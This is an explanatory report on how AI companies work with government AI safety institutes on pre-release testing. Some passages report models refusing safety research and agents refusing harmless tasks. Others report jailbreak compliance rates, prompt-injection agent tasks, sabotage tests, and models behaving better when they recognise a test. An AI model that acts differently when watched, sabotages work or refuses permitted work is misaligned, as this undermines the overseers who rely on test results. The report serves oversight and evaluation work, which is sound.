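# How AI companies respond to government AI safety institutes and to shared testing of frontier models

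## What government testers do and what they need from companies

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without the power to block a release. Britain set up the first in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since created something similar. The institutes focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The leading American developers keep these models' files on their own servers, so an official who wants to examine a model before its release has to ask the company.

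The British institute, UK AISI, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By the end of that year its staff had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Its American counterpart is part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department, and has had three names: the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that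 may threaten national security, and compares American systems with foreign ones. It also has a trade role, guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

### Abilities, safeguards and behaviour

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers of dangerous abilities often use an exercise from computer security called capture the flag. They hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, give the model some software tools, and see whether it can break in and find the text. Scoring is automatic, so a small team can run hundreds of these tests. By late 2025 models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over a tenth of the time in early 2024. Those figures are already out of date. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became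 the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from start to end.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. To test them, an expert asks for forbidden help and looks for a way round the refusal. The most valuable find is a "universal jailbreak", a method that works across many forbidden requests. Testers nearly always find one eventually, so the useful measure is how long it takes. In the *Trends Report*, the institute compared two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of request, the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to break. The institute's testers still found weaknesses in every system they tried.

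The third kind of test examines how a model behaves when nobody is watching closely. UK AISI has the model do safety research inside a simulated AI company and checks whether it secretly sabotages the work. In early 2026, the institute ran an expanded version on pre-release copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. An earlier round on four models found no confirmed sabotage, although two of them often refused to do the safety research.

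A good score on an ability test is fairly solid evidence that a model has the ability, but a poor score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because someone with better prompts, extra training or better tools may get more out of the same model. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* concluded that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe.

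### The days before a release

When the main training run ends, the model is not yet fit for customers. The company's engineers train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, build filters and monitors around it, and save snapshots of it along the way. Company staff test these snapshots during this work. Outside testers usually receive one of the later snapshots and report what they find. The company then decides whether to release the model, and commonly publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. After release, anyone with an account can test the product.

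Outside testers get little time with a model before its release. The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and testers have made public. An AI model did the search and a human spot-checked it, so the figures need some caution. They show that UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The US centre had one week with each. The non-profit evaluator METR had three weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the longer periods disclosed. For many models, nobody has disclosed a figure.

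Three working days is very little by the British institute's own timings from 2024. Its lightest tier of testing, which is fully automated, took a few days to run, or one to two weeks in total once staff had checked and written up the results. A standard round with manual work took one to two weeks of testing. Full attacks by experts, or studies of whether people do a dangerous task better with the model's help, could take several weeks. The institute has better tools now and may well be faster, but such tools do not shorten human studies much. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour, declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take too long to develop.

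The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that a window this long not only delays launch but may also mean that the version tested differs a good deal from the one customers get, because developers keep changing a model until the last moment.

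Testers can also start earlier, during a model's development. The British institute argued in 2024 for testing whenever a model in training passes the previous best, and again after any major update. The case for early testing has since become stronger, because a company can use a new model in its own research before any customer sees it, and a test timed to the launch would miss that use. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* described risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". By then the institute's staff had already begun to test companies' internal monitoring systems by attacking them.

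### What each level of access is worth

Researchers classify access to a model by depth. Black-box access lets a tester send prompts and read answers, white-box access lets the tester see and alter the model's internal workings, and grey-box access falls between the two. Charnock and colleagues built a detailed scheme from these categories, and *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) used it to map the security risks. Google supported the second study, which covers private evaluators but not government regulators. The boundaries are still unsettled, since Charnock and colleagues list a model's raw written reasoning under black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues put it one level higher. The table draws on both works.

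| Access | What a tester can conclude | Cost in secrecy | Cost in staff time and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the model treats ordinary users, after release; filters may hide what it is able to do | None beyond the release itself | Almost none |
| Early version through an interface | Whether obvious dangers or weak safeguards exist before release | Outsiders learn what is coming and how good it is | Staff to run the access; pressure to wait for results |
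| Reduced-safeguard version | Something closer to the upper limit of the model's abilities | A dishonest tester could use it, for example to prepare a cyberattack | A special version to build, host and guard |
| Written reasoning | Whether a poor result came from inability, refusal or holding back | Rivals could use it to train copies of the model | Modest, once the interface exists |
| Internal documents | Whether the company's claims hold up, and where to aim an attack | Design secrets and a list of known weaknesses | Staff to select, redact and explain |
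| Model files and internal workings | The most: hidden abilities, and internal signs of deception | Possible theft of the whole model | Secure premises or custom software, and longer tests |

Reduced-safeguard versions matter because a model that refuses to explain how to culture a virus, for example, may still know how. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have given such versions to government testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes supplying versions that ranged from wholly unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer of defence. The testers also saw live scores from the classifiers, the filters that flag dangerous text, and read documents on the safeguards' design and known flaws.

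This work takes a lot of staff time. Anthropic kept daily channels open to the testers in critical phases. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes meetings about once a week from May to August 2025, with engineers building custom configurations as the British team's results came in. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. As the company fairly noted, this let the testers find failures that a real attacker would have much more trouble reaching. Testers with deep access find more weaknesses, but someone still has to judge how many of them matter outside the test.

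Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Testers want to see it mainly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this effect in OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. They could do this only because OpenAI let them edit the reasoning, which ordinary access does not permit.

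Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic's researchers found signs in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview that it recognised a test without writing so at a rate of 6.5%. It put the suspicion in writing at a rate of 0.8%. Apollo concludes that outside testers should get the same access to a model's internals as the company's own staff, unless the company can show that the testers don't need it. Apollo tests models for a living and would gain from that rule. But both figures come from the developer, and they make it hard to justify relying on written reasoning alone.

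Companies can give testers something that takes less work than a full file of documents. OpenAI once gave METR a simple attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an attestation takes almost no effort to provide, but it reveals very little, and METR had to take the company's word for it.

Companies guard the model files most closely, and they can cite Meta's experience. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete files soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. But a tester can do most white-box work without holding a copy. Charnock and colleagues describe how testers could visit the developer's premises or use interfaces that expose the model's internals while the files stay on the developer's servers. If such arrangements work at scale, the objection to deep access becomes largely about engineering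 effort. Some of the tools are still slow and awkward with large models.

### Company, private and government testers

The developer's own staff have the most access and can test throughout development. But they work for a firm that wants to launch its model, and Hurel and colleagues warn that commercial pressure can leave blind spots even where intentions are good. Third-party evaluators are private or non-profit organisations, separate from both the developer and government. They include Apollo; METR, which measures models' ability to carry out long tasks on their own; and Irregular, which specialises in cyberattack tests. They bring new methods and some independence, though the company usually still decides what they may see.

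Governments can do all of that, and they also know things about weapons and cyberattacks that they cannot tell a private firm. A biologist at a company can check whether a model's answer about a pathogen is correct, but an official with access to intelligence may know which step has held hostile groups back, and so which correct answer is dangerous. The British institute made this argument in 2024, when it said that detailed work on paths to harm often needs highly sensitive information about the people who might cause it. Anthropic accepts the point and credits government testers with deep expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling.

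This advantage has limits in practice. The US centre leads only unclassified evaluations and must work with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies on classified ones. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so the public cannot check that work and must largely trust that the questions and marking are sound.

### Who can stop a release

Most of this testing happens under voluntary written agreements, in which a developer gives a government body access to its models without a legal duty to do so. The two sides agree on which models the testers see, how closely they can examine them and for how long. A company that withdraws may lose goodwill and useful advice, but it pays no fine. A regulation, by contrast, binds every company within its scope, and an authority can punish violations.

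In Britain, developers decide whether to share their models with UK AISI. UK AISI has no legal power to compel them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, and only new legislation could change that. The institute has not asked for such a power, and in October 2026 it stated that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". No other British authority licenses frontier models before release.

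The situation in the United States is similar. NIST's list of the centre's duties includes no authority to hold back a model, and Congress has passed no law requiring developers to get federal approval before a launch. The Commerce Department can use export controls to limit who abroad receives a technology, but that is a different and less precise tool. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans but lets them decide whether to release a model.

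The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for not complying. But even in the EU, developers don't need a licence before they launch a model.

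## 2023 to January 2025: summit promises, the first refusals and the first signed agreements

AI companies began promising outside tests of their models in the summer of 2023, before any government had an institute to carry them out. That June, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a new British taskforce priority access to their models for safety testing, TIME later recounted. A month later the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and eight more companies joined in September.

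The White House signatories promised "internal and external red-teaming", in which people inside and outside a company attack its model to find weaknesses. They also promised to share information with governments about dangerous abilities and about attempts to get round safeguards. A company could keep both promises without giving officials access to a model. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the company's current best, so a cheaper model of equal ability fell outside them. The White House meant the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Congress has still not passed a law to replace them.

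President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents emergency authority over industry, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. But officials still needed a company's consent to run their own tests.

### What the companies agreed at Bletchley

The promise that later caused the most trouble came from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. On 2 November 2023, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met nine developers there: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google (with Google DeepMind), Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China had attended the first day, but Britain planned this session for governments with "aligned values" and a history of security cooperation.

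The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a weakly worded statement by the British chair. The participants "recognised the importance of" working together to test the next generation of models. Tests "should" take place before and after release. The participants also express a "shared ambition" to put this into practice. The statement does not commit any company to hand over a model, set a date for doing so, or specify what happens if a test goes badly.

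Governments recognised their growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". This wording was especially awkward for Britain because most such models came from American companies, which left the main job to the US government. But the text preserved the right of other governments to protect their citizens from models in use on their territory. Governments also planned to share test results with those countries when they could do so safely.

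British ministers described a much firmer arrangement. A UK government press release announced a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models "solely with the companies". A minister went further in the Commons, claiming "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, similarly said in May 2024 that developers had agreed to submit new models to the institute (UKAuthority, *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*).

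Matt Clifford, who had led the negotiations for the prime minister, described the deal more carefully. Six days after the summit, he gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee for its inquiry *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He called the deal a landmark and said the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks. When an MP pressed him on whether it was binding, he replied, "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow."

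Clifford also explained what access Britain wanted. He said testers needed a model in the form that the public would get. If the company planned to offer a chatbot, they should test the model through a chatbot. If customers could train the model further on their own data, testers should be able to do that as well. Testers needed the complete files only if the company planned to release them. This request was modest by today's standards. It would not have covered the reduced-safeguard versions that OpenAI and Anthropic were supplying by 2025, because the public never gets those.

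The institute was still negotiating access agreements with the three companies that had volunteered in June. Clifford called the agreements "hugely complex" because they involved commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. Under one term he disclosed, the testers' access was "logging-free", so that a company could not use the institute's questions to train a later model.

### The access dispute of April 2024

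The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta wanted to know how long the British tests they had agreed to would take and what would happen if the testers found a risk. The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models* summarises that story and adds that no policy stopped a company from releasing a model that had done badly in testing. By then the institute had access to at least one unreleased model, Google's Gemini Ultra.

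In April POLITICO reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have let the institute test a model before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had not yet done so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told POLITICO that pre-deployment testing was "very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to the prospect of separate tests in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

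Both objections had some merit. Clark's fits what Clifford had told MPs about the access agreements, and a young institute with about 30 technical researchers had little time to test a model before its launch. Clegg's followed fairly closely from the Bletchley text, which gave the leading role to the government of the country where a company builds its models. If a dozen governments each wanted a week to test a model, the delays could add up, although testing together could avoid much of this. Neither objection explains why the companies had let the British government announce a landmark agreement without correcting it.

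The institute's own account is consistent with POLITICO's. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published on 20 May, mentions pre-release tests on one unnamed frontier model and "real engagement" from the leading companies. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, did not confirm any models when asked in the Commons which ones the institute would test before release.

In its report that month, the Commons committee called the reported lack of access "a major concern", if true, and asked the government to name any developer that had refused and give the developer's reasons. It thought a refusal would break the agreement reported from Bletchley. That view is hard to reconcile with the text of the chair's statement, but it follows from what ministers had told Parliament.

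The government replied on 10 January 2025, after a general election had brought Labour to power. According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, it said the institute was working with multiple developers, but that it could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. MPs therefore did not get the full account of access they had asked for, but ministers promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. In October 2025, a minister still described its tests as a "voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

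"Refusal" may be too strong a word for what happened in April 2024. Anthropic gave the British institute a near-final copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it on 20 June, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic's account of this test and argues that the access was probably as shallow as it could be, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down or switch off a model's safety filters. The post's argument is only suggestive because it relies on what Anthropic didn't say. But a company can honestly report that a government tested its model even if the testers saw little more than a customer would, and this mattered increasingly as access became routine.

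Clark has since called outside testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", as quoted in CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. The worry about a patchwork of competing national tests remains, and the same article repeats it.

### The Seoul commitments

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list was broader than the one at Bletchley and included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for severe risks. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

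This promise was stronger than any made at Bletchley, because it included a deadline and a condition for stopping. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

The signatories promised much less about government testing. In assessing risks, they were to consider results from outside evaluators and their "home governments", but only "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in their risk assessments. A company could therefore comply by stating publicly that no government had tested its model. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so the wording gave Britain no particular claim on OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. What Meta signed in May was compatible with Clegg's position in April.

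The promise of openness was easier to check, and it has caused more trouble since. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) reports their complaint that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. Google had been the most forthcoming company in the April 2024 dispute, so a company's record on giving access to a model is a poor guide to how promptly it will publish safety information.

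### The US–UK memorandum and the August agreements

Governments had meanwhile begun to address the complaint about duplicate tests. On 1 April 2024 Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between their two institutes. They agreed to align their work on testing, standards and research, to explore staff exchanges, and to run at least one joint test on a model that was already public. The memorandum did not bind any company, but it might let a developer satisfy two governments with one round of preparation.

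In its May progress report, UK AISI said it wanted a network of institutes that would make it "simpler for frontier AI companies to engage with countries" on testing. Governments launched an international network along these lines in November 2024.

The US AI Safety Institute still had no standing arrangement with any developer until 29 August 2024, when NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, called them "just the start". Under the agreements, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute would research how to measure and reduce risks with the companies, and it planned to work closely with its British partner to give them feedback on possible safety improvements.

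The agreements were a clear advance on Bletchley. Named companies had signed a document with a named agency, and the document covered future models as a class. However, the terms that NIST announced had large gaps:

- They set no minimum period for testing, so a company could hand over a model a few days before launch.
- They did not oblige either side to publish the results.
- They gave the institute no power to delay a release, whatever it found.

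A company could also decide how closely testers examined its model. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had no such agreement, although all five had taken part in the Bletchley summit. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs in 2026.

The institutes lacked the power to delay releases partly by their own choice. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding paper for its institute, ruled out responsibility for "any release decisions" and any role in declaring a system safe. There is a good case for this, since an official who certifies a model shares the blame if it later does harm. But it also meant that a developer could complete the testing, receive bad results and still launch on schedule.

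### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The two institutes ran their first joint test within two months of the August agreements, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. They gave Anthropic their first findings before the launch and published a full report on 19 November. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the test and a separate assessment by METR.

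The detailed report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The two teams ran separate tests and compared methods. They first tried each test on practice tasks, checked the results for technical faults that might make the model look weaker than it was, and fixed those faults before running the full set. For comparison, they ran many of the same tests on the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June and on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

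| Test | Run by | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| 29 hacking tasks at the level of a technical non-expert | UK | 90% | 82% |
| 14 hacking tasks at apprentice level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving AI models, where 100% is the best human result | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |
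| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% | 35% |

The hacking results counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. The differences were small. Among the 14 apprentice-level tasks, 36% is five and 29% is four, so the new model led by one task. On the American challenges it was one task behind. These results support only the conclusion that the upgrade had not made the model dramatically better at hacking. That was useful to know before a launch, and was roughly what the testers had set out to learn.

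They had also tuned their software mainly for the two Claude models, which probably raised those models' scores relative to OpenAI's. This bias is sensible in a safety test because it makes a dangerous jump in ability harder to miss, but it makes the table a bad basis for ranking companies. The institutes warned readers against using their results that way.

In biology, the American team used a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Claude did clearly worse than human experts at planning cloning experiments, finding faults in laboratory procedures and reading scientific figures. It matched them on questions about tables, and did slightly better on questions about DNA and protein sequences once the testers gave it software tools. The questions did not deal directly with biological weapons. UK AISI ran its own biology tests but did not publish the findings,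 so the public saw only the less sensitive part of this work.

The safeguards did badly. UK AISI tested the new model with an attack prompt it had written for the earlier Sonnet, based on a publicly known method, and did not adapt it. The model complied with 77.8% of the harmful requests in a public test set at the first attempt, and with 97.8% when the testers allowed five attempts. Attacks of this kind sometimes leave a model too confused to be of much use, but Claude's score on a hard science test barely changed, from 60.6% to 60.1%.

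The model was no safer when it worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task in several steps. A simple template raised its compliance with harmful agent tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. The American team got much the same results with mostly public attacks, and concluded that variants of these attacks made the model help with most harmful requests in every category they tried. Both institutes added that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

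These figures are easy to overstate. Most of the requests came from general collections of harmful questions, and the testers mainly measured whether the model complied. They did not establish whether its answers would have helped a criminal more than a search engine would. A weak safeguard is also less dangerous on a less capable model. Still, the findings might have led the governments to consider delaying the release if they had had the power to do so, but the decision belonged to Anthropic.

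US AISI and UK AISI called the findings preliminary and told readers not to treat them as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a pre-release version, and a later update might have behaved differently. They had also spent far less on running the model than a human expert would have cost for the same work, so the results may have understated its abilities. Their shorter summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, describes the time available only as "limited", without giving a number of days.

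### The joint test of o1

On 18 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a report on their tests of a version of the model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. They compared it with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, but this time the institutes did not report on safeguards.

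On the 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model. It solved every challenge that any of the other models had solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. This was better evidence of a real improvement than the October hacking tests had given, though 40 tasks is a small sample and the challenges had been public for some time. The institutes again had limited time with the model and called their findings preliminary.

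Neither model would cause testers much concern today, but the procedure remained in use. Two governments had tested commercial models before release, sent the developers the results in time for them to act, and published most of their findings. Eight months earlier, it was doubtful that most of the leading companies would take part.

### The companies ask Congress for a permanent institute

The Biden administration had created the American institute, and a new president could close it. In October 2024, while these tests were under way, more than 60 companies, non-profits and universities, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter urging congressional leaders to establish the institute in law before the end of the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, organised the letter.

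The signatories argued that legislation and proper funding would give NIST's work on AI safety some certainty. They also argued that other countries were setting up their own institutes, and that without one, the United States would have less say over the standards its companies would have to meet abroad.

The companies also had practical reasons to support the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic had just signed agreements with it and would have had to start again with any successor. A federal body with expertise could also become the main place for testing, which would address Clegg's complaint about separate tests in each country. The two bills then before Congress, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House, would have made the institute permanent without letting it block a model's release, so companies could still release a model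 despite the institute's findings.

That does not make the support insincere, since a permanent institute would also have been useful to the public, but it helps explain why firms that disliked regulation were lobbying for a government agency. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described a similar pattern a year later, with OpenAI and Anthropic building closer relationships with the testing bodies while the industry tried to avoid strict American and British rules.

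Committees in both chambers had approved the bills, but neither became law before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. On 20 January, his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, ending the requirement that developers report their safety tests to the federal government. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in place.

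## 2024 to 2026: joint tests by the international network of institutes

Governments kept founding institutes while companies worried about facing a separate test in every country. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed in principle to connect the institutes. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) records their "shared ambition" to build a network and lists steps they "may" take, including sharing information about models' abilities and risks, and exchanging tests and data.

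The institutes launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not join in their own right, while Kenya joined without having signed. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes, according to CEPA, but none is a member.

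In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on matters such as interpreting results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members planned to develop common testing practices, which might involve joint exercises and sharing results from national tests "as appropriate", but they did not promise to accept each other's results.

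### The pilot: three scores for one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes had run a pilot in the weeks before the launch. They all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone could download, and their technical staff met weekly to compare notes. The institutes chose old, easy tests because they wanted to learn how to test together, and they expected to find out little about the model.

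One test, GSM8K, consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. Each team showed the model eight solved examples, asked it to reason step by step, and had a program compare its final answers with the correct ones. The other, SQuAD 2.0, checks reading comprehension and includes questions that the text cannot answer, to see whether the model invents something. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

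| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0, accuracy score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, although the two teams used the same eight examples. The three institutes exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together, and found two causes. The teams had set different limits on the length of a reply, and their programs picked out the final answer in different ways. A reply cut off before it reaches an answer counts as wrong, and so does a correct answer that the program fails to recognise. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British score stayed slightly lower, perhaps because that team had used different examples.

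The reading test results were harder to reconcile because nobody had made a mistake. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The American team asked it to reason before answering, wrote detailed instructions, and spent extra time improving them. Its score was more than nine points above the British one. Both scores are valid, but the American score is closer to what the model can do with expert help, while the British score is closer to what it does when someone simply asks. In a test of a dangerous ability, a gap of that size could put the same model above one government's danger threshold and below another's.

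The institutes discussed registering their methods before a test to settle such choices in advance. The American team also ran a general knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had given it worked examples only in English. Members concluded that native speakers should help with multilingual tests.

### Ten languages

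The network's next exercise, in February 2025, did involve native speakers. Singapore led it, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK taking part. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot, does not appear among the participants. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

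The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards (jailbreaks). Singapore ran the tests, and reviewers in each institute judged whether the replies were safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable, against 73.7% for the other. Results in other languages were generally within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave an acceptable reply only about half the time. Both models did worse on privacy questions in English than in some other languages.

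Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on slightly different computing setups. The results also depended on who judged the replies. The institutes had an AI model grade every reply as well, and its verdicts differed from the human ones in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common kind of disagreement, a reply began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the AI judge rated the reply safe because of the warning.

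Human reviewers could not always apply one standard. The Canadian institute reviewed the Cantonese replies from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt involved copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the supposed violation was legal there. Each language also had few reviewers, and the reported results came from a single run, so small differences between languages mean little.

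Companies have made some use of this work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, cites the exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) as evidence that safety training can be less effective in languages other than English.

### Agents

The same nine members ran the largest exercise so far, on AI agents. They published it in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). Institutes have many more choices to disagree about when they test agents than when they test chatbots.

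Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. The agents worked with simulated tools, so they could not send real money or data. Some tasks were openly criminal, while in others the user's request was harmless but a file contained hidden instructions to steal data. The testers used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. A large closed-weight model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and a smaller open-weight model passed 23%.

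Those rates include failures that were not dangerous. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use its tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Some also appeared to notice that their surroundings were simulated. AI judges were less reliable with these agents than with chatbots. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time.

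Members then varied the test to see what changed the result. France tried another model and a simpler set of instructions for the AI judge. South Korea varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones usually did better, with one unexplained exception in the fraud tasks.

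The UK led a separate strand on hacking. With Australia and the EU's AI Office, it tested two open-weight models on 119 tasks, starting from a common setup and changing one setting at a time. The choice of task set affected success far more than anything else. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference, and the models solved almost no additional tasks when the limit on text processed per attempt was doubled from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words).

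Higher temperatures did hurt one of the models, but the sources disagree on which. Seah and colleagues report that it was Model E, while UK AISI's summary identifies Model F. Their full report is probably right, since it traces the difference to other settings that limited the randomness of Model F's output. Both models also ran into faults in the test environment on between 13% and 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may be too low. Another institute with better-maintained software could have got a higher score from the same model.

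The United States is missing from this list of participants too, although the testers used American code for the harder hacking tasks. According to slides by Korea AISI, the network had no settled chair between the Paris summit in February 2025 and July of that year. The slides also mention the change of administration in Washington, which may explain the American absence.

### Public models, private agreements

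The network has not published a joint test of any model identified as unreleased. Every model it has named was open-weight, so members could download it without asking a developer. The large closed-weight model in the agent exercise remains unnamed, but Seah and colleagues give no sign that it was unreleased.

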